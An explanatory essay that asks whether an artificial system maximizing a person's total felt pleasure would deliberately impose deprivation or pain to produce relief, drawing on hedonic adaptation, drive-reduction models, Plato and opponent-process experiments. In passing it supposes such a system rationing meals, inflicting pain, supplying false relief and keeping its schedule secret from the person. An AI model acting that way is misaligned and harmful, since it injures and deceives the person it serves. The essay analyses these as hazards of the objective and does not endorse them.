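# Would a Maximizer of Total Pleasure Schedule Deprivation and Relief?

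## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people to get used to their circumstances. Most of the pleasure of a lasting improvement fades with time, and a lasting misfortune comes to hurt somewhat less. People also tend to enjoy a thing more when it follows something worse. Psychologists have studied both tendencies for decades, largely to understand why wealth and comfort do less for happiness than people expect. Together, these tendencies raise the question of whether an agent whose task is to make people feel as good as possible would deliberately deprive them of things and then provide relief.

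Suppose an artificial system manages one person's circumstances, with instructions to maximize the sum of that person's felt pleasure. It improves those circumstances until they reach the ceiling, the highest level the available resources allow. The person is delighted at first but gradually gets used to them. The system has nothing better to provide, so it cannot bring the delight back by adding more, but it could take things away and return them later. The question is whether it would. If so, a system that followed its instructions exactly might ration meals or company, or inflict pain so that the person feels pleasure when it stops.

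### What the maximizer counts

A cumulative-pleasure maximizer is an agent that chooses its actions to make the sum of felt pleasure minus felt displeasure over time as large as possible. The idea is old. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain themselves. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously plot the intensity of a person's pleasure as a curve, so that the area between the curve and the zero line would give the quantity of happiness.

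Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) supplied the axioms in *Back to Bentham?*. Their basic unit is the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment, and their zero is the neutral point, the experience that is "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". They illustrate the neutral point with temperature. Someone who keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail will eventually report that both hands feel alike, neither hot nor cold. Different things can feel neutral at different times, but the neutral feeling itself stays the same, so it can serve as a fixed zero.

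The axioms imply that adding a neutral stretch to a life leaves the total unchanged, and that adding a wholly unpleasant stretch never raises it. A maximizer could therefore have a reason to cause suffering only if it made other moments feel better, and by enough to outweigh the suffering itself. Every argument for scheduled lows depends on this effect on other moments.

The sum also requires each moment's score to include the effects of earlier moments. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, the appeal of a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer, so the sum must be over feelings rather than activities. *Back to Kahneman* objects that such separable episodes may be hard to identify in real life. This objection matters when measuring a person's total, but much less in a simple model that generates the feelings itself.

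The total counts pleasure as the person experiences it, which can differ sharply from how the person remembers it. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed from 14°C to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and added more, yet 69 percent chose to repeat it, apparently because it ended less painfully. A maximizer of total pleasure would not add the extra 30 seconds, though a system that maximized pleasant memories might.

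Felt pleasure, or liking, also differs from wanting, the motivation to get something. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in two reward-related brain regions. They never ate voluntarily, but still showed normal facial signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution reached their mouths. The objective counts liking, so a schedule that makes a person crave more without enjoying more does not increase the total.

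The last choice is whether to count later pleasure in full or to discount it, which means counting it for less than the same pleasure now. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) describes both options in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the task has a natural end, the agent can maximize a plain sum. If it may go on without limit, the agent usually multiplies a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a pleasure ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. Scheduled deprivation gives up pleasure now for more enjoyment later, so it compares less favorably under discounting than under the plain sum. Kahneman and colleagues also defend the plain sum on principle, because the total of an experience, unlike a decision, has no particular date from which the other moments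 would be distant.

### Level, baseline and contrast

The level is how good a person's circumstances or consumption are at a given moment, before any comparison. The baseline is the standard against which the person feels that level, and it moves toward what the person has lately had. Adaptation is this movement. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, trace the model to the psychologist Harry Helson, who took the baseline to be an average of past levels. In the version that economists came to use, recent levels weigh more than distant ones:

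felt pleasure = level − baseline

next baseline = baseline + *a* × (level − baseline)

The number *a* sets the speed of adaptation. At 1 the baseline jumps all the way to the latest level, and at 0 it never moves. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week with *a* at one half, for some good such as hours of sunshine:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
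| Level | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Felt pleasure | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Tuesday and Friday both have five hours of sun, but Tuesday is a good day and Friday is a bad one because Wednesday came between them. From Friday on, the level stays constant and the feeling gradually returns toward zero. A cumulative-pleasure maximizer cares only about the total of the bottom row, which is 4.25.

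The puzzle about withholding arises only when feeling fades because a person's baseline has shifted. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish this from desensitization, in which a person responds less to everything. Someone whose baseline has shifted still notices small changes, perhaps more keenly than before. A desensitized person hardly notices them, and would presumably get little from having something taken away and restored.

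How far people adapt also varies from one thing to another. In a comparison that Frederick and Loewenstein report, 22 lottery winners rated their life satisfaction at 4.0 on a five-point scale, against 3.8 for a control group. But people living beside a new highway were as irritated by the noise after sixteen months as after four, and in one study of 900 cosmetic and plastic surgery patients, the share who were satisfied rose from 70 percent at three months to 85 percent four years later (though patients may be reluctant to admit regret). Where the baseline barely moves, pleasure does not fade, so deprivation would have nothing to restore. Some experiences, such as eating an average pizza, are also pleasant without any favourable comparison. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant to the formula for such cases. A fully adapted person then still feels some pleasure, which an interruption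 could take away.

Contrast is the effect of a comparison on how good or bad an experience feels. A gray square looks lighter on black than on white, and *Changing the Tune* describes the same pattern in music, where listeners rate a piece higher after bad pieces than after good ones. A moving baseline produces contrast over time, but a single striking comparison can also produce it. Contrast may work only between experiences of the same kind. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people rated a face 0.23 points lower for each point by which the previous face was more attractive than average, but the effect disappeared when faces alternated with ringtones. If this holds more widely, a bad dinner would do little to make a concert afterwards more enjoyable.

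Tversky and Griffin argue in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being* that a past event affects present happiness both as a standard for judging the present and directly, as a good or bad memory, and that its overall effect is the balance of the two. A period of misery would make ordinary life look better, but it would also leave a miserable memory.

A more basic doubt is that deprivation might change how people rate their feelings without changing the feelings themselves. Anyone who rates their happiness from 0 to 100 has to decide what 100 means, and a hard year may change the answer. In that case deprivation would raise scores without adding pleasure, and a system that relied on ratings could not tell the difference. Some evidence does not depend on ratings. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a study of injured veterans in which those with severe past injuries kept a finger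 in hot water for 58 seconds on average, and those with milder injuries for 27. They call this compelling but not conclusive, since the first group may have thought they ought to endure more. *A System Computational Model of Implicit Emotional Learning* reports an experiment in which rats that moved from a 32 percent sugar solution to a 4 percent one began fewer bouts of licking than rats that had only ever had the 4 percent. Since rats don't use rating scales, this makes it hard to explain contrast by changes in ratings alone, although licking may reflect wanting as much as liking.

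### Spacing, deprivation and pain for the sake of relief

The popular case for lows tends to mix together several quite different policies that a maximizer could arrange. HedWeb's *The Other Side of Happiness* says that a sharper contrast with unpleasant experience brings more pleasure. Its examples are a hot spa after a freezing pool, friends after a period of isolation, and a couple's first date in a year crowded with childcare.

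Spacing means leaving neutral gaps between pleasures, with no felt suffering. The couple's year may have been like that, if they were too busy to mind. Repetition without gaps can dull a pleasure. Frederick and Loewenstein mention people who ate a small serving of their chosen ice cream on eight consecutive days and liked it less as the days passed, and they wonder whether one serving a week for eight weeks would have had the opposite effect. Deprivation means withholding something so that the person feels its absence as unpleasant, as a lonely person feels isolation. Causing pain for the relief goes further by introducing something bad so that the person can enjoy its ending. Relief here means the pleasure felt when pain, fear or want ends or lessens. It can be strong enough that participants in *The importance of context* rated a moderately painful stimulus as pleasant when it came in place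 of a worse one, though with more dread beforehand.

Only deprivation and deliberate pain involve suffering. A neutral gap lowers the total only by whatever pleasure might have filled it, whereas a period of hunger or pain also subtracts from the total, and later pleasure has to make up the difference. The schedule alone does not show which kind of break someone is taking, because a week without coffee is a neutral gap for an occasional drinker and a deprivation for someone who has four cups a day. So evidence that people enjoy things more after a break does not show that they need to suffer during it.

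### A running example

A small case with invented numbers makes the competing answers easier to compare. One person lives through a series of periods, and in each period the system may choose any level up to 10. The person has been at 10 for a long time, so the baseline is also 10. After each period, the baseline moves halfway to the level the person has just had, as in the week of sunshine. Felt pleasure is the level minus the baseline, and there is no discounting.

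If the system keeps the level at 10, the person feels neutral in every period, so the total is zero no matter how long this continues. The question is whether some other sequence of levels, none above 10, has a total greater than zero.

Economists have studied a similar problem. *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) uses the same kind of moving baseline, with an added term for comparison with other people, for a consumer who must spread a fixed budget over several periods. If the baseline starts low enough, the best plan is to start with modest consumption and keep increasing it, so that every period feels like an improvement. A person already at the ceiling has no room to do this. But when the baseline is too high for the budget, the best plan can include periods of no consumption, which lower the baseline and allow for increases afterwards. This result comes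 from a particular assumption about how losses feel, and much of the disagreement over the puzzle concerns assumptions of that sort.

There are six competing answers. The first is that lows are necessary because pleasure is only relief from some need or pain. This is close to an older view in psychology, described by Berridge (2018) in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, that reward is the reduction of an unpleasant drive. The second is that lows increase total pleasure after enough repetition, because the pleasant after-effect of a familiar pain grows stronger each time. The third is that lows increase the total only if feelings respond unevenly to gains and losses, for instance if the tenth unit of loss hurts much less than the first. The fourth is that the system should arrange one rare, extreme low so that everything else feels good by comparison. The fifth is that neutral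 gaps provide all the benefit, so the suffering is unnecessary. The sixth is that a system able to change the baseline directly might do better than any schedule of lows. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers a similar possibility when it discusses whether artificial minds could run on "gradients of bliss" instead of pleasure and pain.

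## The view that pleasure is relief, so lows must be supplied

If all pleasure is relief from some pain or need, a person who lacks nothing cannot feel pleasure. The person at the ceiling in the running example would then stay at neutral until the system gave them something to want. A maximizer would therefore have to cause lows to produce any pleasure in such a person.

Philosophers have long linked pleasure and pain. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates rubs his leg in his prison cell and feels pleasure follow the pain. He finds the connection odd, because the two never come to a man at the same time, yet whoever pursues one generally has to take the other as well.

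In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Callicles, who defends a life of large appetites, holds a bolder version of this view. Socrates asks him to imagine two men who store wine, honey and milk in jars. One man has sound jars and can rest once they are full. The other man's jars leak, so he must refill them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Callicles prefers the leaky jars. He says that a man who has taken his fill lives "like a stone", with no joy or pain, and that a pleasant life needs the largest possible inflow. Socrates answers that a large inflow needs a large outflow, and compares this life to that of the plover, a bird said to drink water and then eject it.

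In Plato's *Philebus* (1925 translation), Socrates observes that people with a fever feel thirst and cold more sharply than healthy people, and feel greater pleasure when they relieve them. He concludes that anyone looking for the most intense pleasures should look at disease rather than health. But he is asking only about intensity, and leaves aside whether the sick have more pleasure than the well, which is the question that matters for a maximizer of total pleasure. Later in the dialogue, he describes people who say they would not wish to live without hunger and thirst, because they so enjoy satisfying them.

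Aristotle noticed that some people make themselves thirsty on purpose because they have little else to enjoy, and he saw nothing wrong with it if the thirst was harmless. He also thought that many people find a neutral state painful. In the eighteenth century, the Italian economist Pietro Verri argued that pleasure is the ending of pain. Immanuel Kant agreed that pain must come before pleasure, and he advised the young to put off gratification so that their enjoyment could keep growing. This advice is milder than the theory behind it, since putting off a pleasure need not hurt. *Laziness and the Cunning of Nature* (2019) describes a related idea in Kant's *Anthropology*: people tend toward idleness, and nature gives them a kind of pain that drives them to act. Arthur Schopenhauer held that satisfaction only removes a want and that boredom soon follows.

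### Reward as the reduction of a drive

The psychologist Clark Hull turned the idea into a scientific theory in 1943, and it dominated the study of motivation for about two decades. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave it a mathematical form. An animal's body has several variables to keep in order, such as temperature and glucose, and each has an ideal value. The drive, *D*, measures how far the body is from its ideal point, and the reward from an event is the amount by which the drive falls:

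*r* = *D*(now) − *D*(next)

Water that lowers the drive from 6 to 2 gives a reward of 4, and anything that raises it from 2 to 6 gives −4. At the ideal point the drive is zero and cannot fall, so no event can give a positive reward, which is Callicles' complaint about the stone. Keramati and Gutkin use the reward *r* as the signal from which an animal learns. The relief view needs the further assumption that *r* is felt pleasure.

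Adding up the rewards over a series of periods gives a simple result:

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₙ₋₁ − *D*ₙ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₙ

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The total depends only on the person's starting and ending states. If both are the ideal point, the total is zero, whether the person was comfortable throughout or went through a hundred rounds of thirst and drinking. This is a more exact version of Socrates' reply to Callicles.

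Hungry people enjoy food more, but going hungry first does not raise their total pleasure. Keramati and Gutkin define drive so that it grows faster than the shortage behind it, which means the same meal gives a hungrier animal more reward. In an invented example, drive is the square of the number of missed meals, so missing three meals raises it from 0 to 1, then 4, then 9. The next meal lowers it from 9 to 4, a reward of 5, whereas someone who had missed only one meal would get a reward of 1. But missing the three meals caused losses of 1, 3 and 5, and eating three meals gives back 5, 3 and 1, so the gains and losses cancel. An experiment that recorded only how much people enjoyed the first meal would leave out those losses and make the fast look beneficial.

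Discounting changes the result. Suppose the system raises a contented person's drive by 6 and removes it three periods later:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive before | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | |
| Drive after | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | |
| Felt pleasure | −6 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Value at γ = 0.9 | −6 | 0 | 0 | +4.37 | −1.63 |

The pain comes first and counts in full, while the relief comes later and counts for less. Keramati and Gutkin show that this holds for any path that ends at the ideal point. Under discounting, *D*₁ appears in the sum once as −*D*₁ and once as +γ*D*₁, so it no longer cancels completely. The same happens to every later drive, which leaves:

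total = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

For the thirsty person, this is 0 − 0.1 × (6 + 5.4 + 4.86), or −1.626. Since *D*₀ is fixed, the total can rise only if the sum in brackets shrinks, which means bringing the person close to the ideal point quickly and keeping them there. Maximizing discounted reward is therefore the same task as minimizing discounted deviation from the ideal. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) restate the result in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* and note that it requires discounting.

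Keramati and Gutkin illustrate the difference with a walker who is dropped on a hillside and has an hour to reach a pickup point. Each step down is a reward and each step up is a punishment. If all steps count equally, every route between the two points scores the same. If earlier steps count for more, the best route goes straight down, stays at the bottom as long as possible and climbs only at the end. They also predict that an animal offered a pleasant event that lowers its drive and an unpleasant one that raises it will take the pleasant one first, which is the opposite of the order in a schedule of deprivation and relief.

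So the relief view gives a maximizer a reason to avoid lows if it discounts the future, and no reason to cause or avoid them if it doesn't. Callicles was right that the satisfied person feels nothing, but the life he defended, of constantly refilling leaky jars, is no better in total.

### How much does indifference settle?

Indifference is not very reassuring, because an undiscounting maximizer would have no reason to relieve a thirsty person today rather than next year, as long as the relief came before the count ended. Keramati and Gutkin point out that a path with deviations large enough to threaten survival can score the same as the shortest path to the ideal point. Small extra considerations would then decide what the maximizer did. If restoring the water took effort, it might not cut off the supply. If it counted the relief but not the thirst, it would count each round of thirst and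 relief as a gain of 6 and have a reason to keep repeating them.

A system that learns by trial and error may avoid extremes more than its objective requires. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its ideal point and could move one unit at a time. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units away, because each step in the wrong direction brought an immediate punishment. They report that the agent also avoided extremes when future rewards were not discounted. A system that could plan a whole cycle in advance would lack this protection, because it could account for the later relief, which would cancel the punishment.

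The table also shows zero displeasure in periods 1 and 2 because the drive is not changing, but the person is still thirsty, and real thirst hurts for as long as it lasts. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles concedes that hunger and thirst are painful, and Socrates adds that the pleasure of drinking stops at the same moment as the thirst. If thirst also adds displeasure equal to a tenth of the drive in every period it lasts, the example loses 0.6 in each of three periods. The undiscounted total would then be −1.8, so even a maximizer that does not discount would avoid lows.

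Boredom, however, is the best argument for the relief view. Suppose that Aristotle was right about the neutral state, and that a person left at the ideal point loses 1 per period through boredom. Four periods of comfort then bring a loss of 4, while the thirst cycle brings a loss of only 1.8, even counting the pain of continuing thirst, provided that thirsty people are not also bored. A maximizer with only these two options would choose thirst. But it would usually have others, because boredom is a need for something to do, and a walk or a difficult puzzle can meet that need without making anyone thirsty. Kant's point about idleness supports giving people activity, and pain is only one way to get them to act.

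There are also good reasons to cause a low besides the pleasure of relief. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a warning signal each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the rats learned to warm themselves at the signal, and the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Warming up in advance can take the body away from its ideal temperature, but it prevents a larger deviation later. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to fever, which can help the body clear an infection. A maximizer would accept a painful vaccination for the same reason, even if the patient felt no pleasure when the needle came out.

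### When a cycle leaves a profit

The total comes to zero only if the person feels the drive rise as fully as they feel it fall. Plato saw that this need not happen. In the *Philebus*, Socrates and Protarchus agree that people are unaware of most changes in their bodies, such as growth, and that only large changes cause pleasure or pain. The *Timaeus* (1929 translation) applies this to emptying and filling. When a part of the body empties gradually and refills abundantly, as in Plato's example of perfume, the person feels only the refilling and gets "the greatest pleasures" without pain.

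If pleasure is relief and gradual deprivation goes unnoticed, a cycle of deprivation and relief yields more total pleasure than staying at the ideal point. Suppose a person notices only changes of 2 or more per period. Their drive rises by 1 in each of six periods, which they don't feel, and then falls by 6 in the seventh, which they feel as +6. Ten rounds give +60, while a person kept at the ideal point would have zero. Discounting reduces the gain but does not remove it. At a factor of 0.9 per period, the relief in the first round is still worth about 3.2.

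The total depends on how quickly the drive changes. If it rises by 6 at once and then falls by 1 in each of six periods, the person feels the rise but doesn't notice the gradual fall, so the total is −6. Plato gives burns and cuts as examples, because they injure the body suddenly and heal slowly. A system that cut something off abruptly and restored it gradually would therefore cause pain without the pleasure of relief.

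For the cycle to increase total pleasure, the person must also not feel the lack. The simple formula would let a shortage build up indefinitely, provided that each step was small. But real thirst becomes unpleasant however slowly it develops, so the best time to bring water is just before that happens. Because the person doesn't suffer while waiting, this is spacing rather than deprivation, and it gives the system no reason to let them go thirsty.

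People can also start to mind a lack when they think about it. Warren (2010) discusses Protarchus's qualification about the pleasures of learning, that forgetting something is not painful in itself but can become so when a person reflects on what they have forgotten and needs the knowledge. Similarly, someone might not miss a perfume until they found out that a machine was withholding it. A maximizer that relied on unfelt lacks would then have a reason to keep its schedule secret.

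A cycle of deprivation and relief can also produce net pleasure if the relief is false. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste, before digestion, how much a food will reduce the drive. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, and why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Suppose a system makes someone hungry, causing 6 units of displeasure, and then gives them sips of a sweet drink that each feel like a reduction of 2. The drive never falls, so the next sip can be just as pleasant. Three sips offset the displeasure of the hunger, and every further sip adds net pleasure.

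This is the most worrying case for the relief view, because the person suffers and the total still goes up. It depends on the person not noticing. Keramati and Gutkin note that animals can learn to correct such estimates, in which case the sips would lose their appeal. The hunger would also keep hurting and could become dangerous. But Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable assumes that the estimates are right on average, and a system that controlled someone's food could keep them wrong.

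### Pleasures that follow no pain

Plato rejected the view that all pleasure is relief. The *Republic* offers smells as a counterexample. They can be very pleasant, and they come suddenly, with no pain before or after. The *Philebus* adds the pleasures of pure colors, simple shapes and clear single notes. Plato concedes elsewhere in the *Republic* that most of the strong pleasures of the body are reliefs of pain, but a few exceptions are enough to undermine the case for lows. If someone who lacks nothing can still enjoy the smell of a rose, the system can give them that pleasure without depriving them first.

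A defender of the relief view can answer that the rose fills a lack the person had not noticed. Plato himself gives this answer. The *Timaeus* treats perfume as refilling something that had emptied too gradually to feel, and the *Philebus* describes the want behind these pleasures as "painless and unconscious". This answer saves the relief view, but it removes the theory's reason to make people suffer, because pleasure now requires only an earlier lack, not an earlier pain. It also makes the theory much harder to test. A physiologist can measure how much water a body is short of, but it isn't clear what someone is short of before they look at a circle. Keramati and Gutkin limit their own theory to rewards that some bodily system regulates, and they leave social rewards and the pleasure of novelty as an open problem.

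Even food may give some pleasure that has nothing to do with need. To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus, *T*, to the reward from very tasty food. In their simulation, hungry agents with ordinary food stopped eating at the ideal point, while those with tasty food went past it. The bonus can make it worthwhile to repeat the cycle of hunger and eating, because a full person has to get hungry again before they can eat comfortably. If hunger takes away 6 units of pleasure and the meal gives back 6 plus a bonus of 1, each round produces a net gain of 1. But if the meal comes three periods after the hunger and pleasure is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period, the same round produces a net loss of about 0.9, and the bonus would have to be about 2.2 to offset it.

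But the bonus does not depend on hunger. Hunger only makes room for the next meal, and ordinary digestion does that too, so the system could serve a little of the tasty food whenever there was room.

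## The view that repeated pain comes to pay for itself

In the drive model, a hundred rounds of thirst and drinking add up to the same total as one. The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit instead proposed that a painful or frightening event sets off a pleasant after-effect, and that with repetition the event feels less bad while the after-effect grows. If it grows enough, each new round brings more pleasure than pain. A maximizer would then have a reason to put someone through the early rounds, which bring more pain than pleasure, to reach the later ones.

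*An opponent-process theory of motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) applied the idea to pleasures as well as pains. *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) reviewed the experiments that followed. It begins with the passage from the *Phaedo* about Socrates' leg.

### How the after-effect grows

The theory divides the feeling that an event causes into two parts. The a-process is the direct feeling, such as fear during a fall. It starts at once, closely follows the event's strength and stops when the event stops. It sets off the b-process, an opposite feeling that starts, builds and fades slowly.

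The person's feeling at any moment is the difference between the two processes. At first there is almost no b-process, so the fear is at its height. As the b-process builds, the fear weakens, even if the danger is unchanged. When the event ends, the a-process disappears but the b-process continues for a while, and the person feels good until it fades. Solomon compares this to color vision. A pure red light looks rich at first and duller after 30 seconds, and when it goes off, the observer sees a green afterimage.

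Repetition changes only the b-process, which strengthens with use and weakens with disuse. A stronger b-process starts sooner, rises higher and lasts longer. But it strengthens only if the next event comes before the last b-process has faded. Solomon calls the time it takes to fade the "critical decay duration". If the events are further apart than that, the after-effect stays as small as it was at first.

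Unlike the relief view, this theory doesn't require a prior need, so a pleasure can leave distress behind even in someone who lacked nothing. In what he calls a brief, incomplete experiment, Solomon put a bottle in the mouths of sleeping babies about 12 hours old, who are usually neither hungry nor thirsty. They woke and sucked. When he took the bottle away after a minute, they cried for several minutes and then went back to sleep.

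### The evidence from dogs, ducklings and parachutists

*Recent Experiments Testing an Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) describes how Solomon and his colleagues gave dogs 10-second shocks to the hind feet and recorded their heart rates. The average heart rate of six dogs rose for about five seconds, then began to fall while the shock was still on. After the shock, it dropped below the resting rate and recovered slowly. Stronger shocks produced a larger rise and a larger fall. In a "veteran" dog that had received hundreds of shocks over several weeks, heart rate hardly rose during the shock, but it fell far more afterwards and took longer to recover.

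The theory predicts this pattern, though the veteran's curve comes from a single dog. The curve also shows only heart rate, and a slow heart rate after a shock could reflect relief or just a bodily correction that the dog did not feel.

The best evidence on timing comes from ducklings, which become attached to a moving object soon after hatching and give distress calls when it disappears. Solomon's colleague Starr showed four groups of ducklings a stand-in mother for six minutes each. Three groups saw it for twelve 30-second periods, with gaps of one, two or five minutes depending on the group. The fourth saw it for six minutes without a break. Starr measured how long the ducklings called during the minute after each separation.

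With one-minute gaps, the calling grew until it filled about three quarters of the minute. It grew less with two-minute gaps and not at all with five-minute gaps, so the critical decay duration was probably between two and five minutes. The ducklings in the fourth group called as much at their first separation as the one-minute group did at its twelfth. The fourth group had had no chance to learn that calling brought the mother back, which counts against learning as the explanation.

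Starr also found that the b-process was easier to build up a second time. The ducklings stopped calling after several days apart from the stand-in mother, but it then took fewer exposures than before to build the calling up again. When the stand-in honked, the calling grew even with gaps longer than five minutes, so a stronger pleasure seems to need a longer rest between exposures. Similarly, rats given food pellets at intervals developed a habit of drinking heavily between pellets, but only when the pellets came less than about 200 seconds apart. Solomon attributes the drinking to a craving for the taste.

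These experiments support the half of the theory in which pleasure leads to distress. The groups were small, with five to seven ducklings each where Solomon gives the size. A maximizer that wanted to use pain would need evidence for the other half, in which pain leads to pleasure.

The most direct animal evidence comes from an experiment by Overmier and colleagues that Solomon describes. They gave dogs 300 shocks and turned on a signal just as some of the shocks ended. They later judged the dogs' fear by how hard the dogs worked to avoid shock. A signal that had accompanied the first 40 shocks made the dogs slightly more fearful, while one that had accompanied the last 40 reduced their effort by about 40 percent. The moment after a shock had apparently become better after hundreds of shocks, though the dogs' reduced fear doesn't show that they felt pleasure.

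Solomon's evidence about people came from reports and observation. New sauna bathers described pain and burning followed by brief relief, whereas experienced ones described one to two hours of exhilaration. Military parachutists on their first jumps were terrified, then stunned, then talkative for about ten minutes. After many jumps, they felt a thrill during the fall and a high that often lasted two to three hours. One sport parachutist told Solomon that his high lasted eight hours.

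These reports are the best evidence that pain could lead to enough pleasure to outweigh it, because a mild pleasure that lasts for hours can add up to more than a short terror. But most people who keep jumping out of aircraft like it, and those who found the exhilaration too small a reward have presumably stopped. Jumpers also have skills to be proud of and friends to celebrate with, which a system that frightened someone against their will would not provide.

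Solomon called his own account "a puritan's theory" because it implies that repeated pleasures become much less enjoyable and create new ways to suffer, while repeated pains become much less unpleasant and create new sources of pleasure.

### When pain would turn a profit

Whether a maximizer should act on this depends on one number. Let *A* be the total size of the a-process, meaning its strength added up over the time it lasts, and let the b-process have *k* times that total. Then:

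net pleasure from a painful event = −*A* + *kA* = −(1 − *k*)*A*

net pleasure from a pleasant event = *A* − *kA* = (1 − *k*)*A*

If *k* is below 1, pleasures raise the total and pains lower it, as common sense suggests. At 1, neither changes the total. Above 1, pains raise it and pleasures lower it. The after-effect of a pain must therefore grow until *k* is above 1 for the pain to add to the total, since growth from 0.4 to 0.9 only makes the loss smaller.

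Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pain has an *A* of 10 and that *k* starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 with each exposure until it reaches 1.4. Suppose also that the exposures come close enough together for the b-process to keep growing.

| Exposure | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Net pleasure | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
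| Running total | −6 | −18 | −21 | −21 | −20 | −11 | −3 | +1 |

The total falls to −21 before it starts to recover, and it becomes positive at the 14th exposure. From then on, every exposure adds 4. A maximizer would therefore accept the early losses if it had time for a thousand exposures, but not if it had time for only ten.

The result depends on how far *k* can rise. If *k* stopped at 1.1, the total would not become positive until the 29th exposure, and if it stopped at 1, the person would never recover the 21 units. Discounting can also keep the total negative. If each exposure counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, even an endless series totals about −1.4.

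With the same numbers, the system does best to crowd pains together but space pleasures out. Fourteen pleasures of size 10, spaced far enough apart to keep *k* at 0.4, yield 6 each, or 84 in total. If the system crowded them together, the running total would peak at 21 and fall slightly below zero by the 14th.

Crowding can even make pain the better source of pleasure. A spaced pleasure yields 6 and a well-practised pain only 4, but if the pleasure needs five periods to itself and the pain needs one, the pains yield 20 in the time that the pleasure yields 6. The system would have to keep repeating the pain, because *k* falls with disuse. Starr's results with ducklings suggest that a second course would lose less than the first. If *k* rose by 0.2 per exposure instead of 0.1, the second course would lose at most 12 and become positive at the 8th exposure.

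### An after-effect can seem to grow when *k* does not

Solomon's evidence shows that responses to repeated events weaken and their after-effects strengthen, but this could happen even if *k* never changed. When events come close together, the b-process from one is still running when the next begins, so it makes the next pain milder and adds to the pleasure afterwards.

The running example shows how. Its moving baseline behaves like a b-process with *k* fixed at 1. Suppose the system takes everything away from the person at the ceiling in every other period, so that the level alternates between 0 and 10:

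| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Baseline | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 6.88 | 3.44 |
| Felt pleasure | −10 | +5 | −7.5 | +6.25 | −6.88 | +6.56 |

The pleasure that follows each loss eventually offsets its pain exactly, so repeating the cycle produces no net gain. An observer might conclude that the suffering was starting to produce one, because each loss feels milder than the last (−10, −7.5, −6.88) and each return feels better (+5, +6.25, +6.56). The total after six periods is still −6.56. If the level then stays at 10, the remaining after-effect raises the total to exactly zero.

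Starr's main result could be an accumulation of this kind, since five minutes would let each b-process fade before the next exposure. The faster regrowth after several days is harder to explain this way and suggests that something in the ducklings had changed. A better test for pain would give one shock to an experienced animal and one to a new animal, both after a long rest, and compare their whole after-effects.

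### Models of a falling set point

Several researchers have since turned the theory into equations, mostly to explain addiction. In their models, pleasures that come close together lower the set point, the level of feeling a person returns to between events. The researchers disagree about whether *k* can exceed 1.

Karin, Raz and Alon (2021), in *An opponent process for alcohol addiction*, propose a hormonal mechanism. Alcohol triggers the release of beta-endorphin, an opiate-like substance the body makes, and of hormones that cause the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which suppresses beta-endorphin. Over weeks of drinking, the hormones that stimulate the adrenal glands also make them grow. The larger glands release more cortisol, which brings beta-endorphin back down to its normal level. If the person stops drinking, the enlarged glands keep beta-endorphin below normal for weeks. This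 fits evidence that cortisol is about three times higher in people with alcohol problems while they are drinking, but researchers have hardly studied the growth of the glands directly.

In this model, beta-endorphin responds to relative changes in average intake. Going from one drink to two has the same effect as going from two to four, and going back has the opposite effect. Karin and colleagues prove that the response to a single episode adds up to zero, meaning *k* is 1, if the episode is small enough for the system to respond proportionally. Repetition makes the highs smaller and the lows deeper, but the average stays the same.

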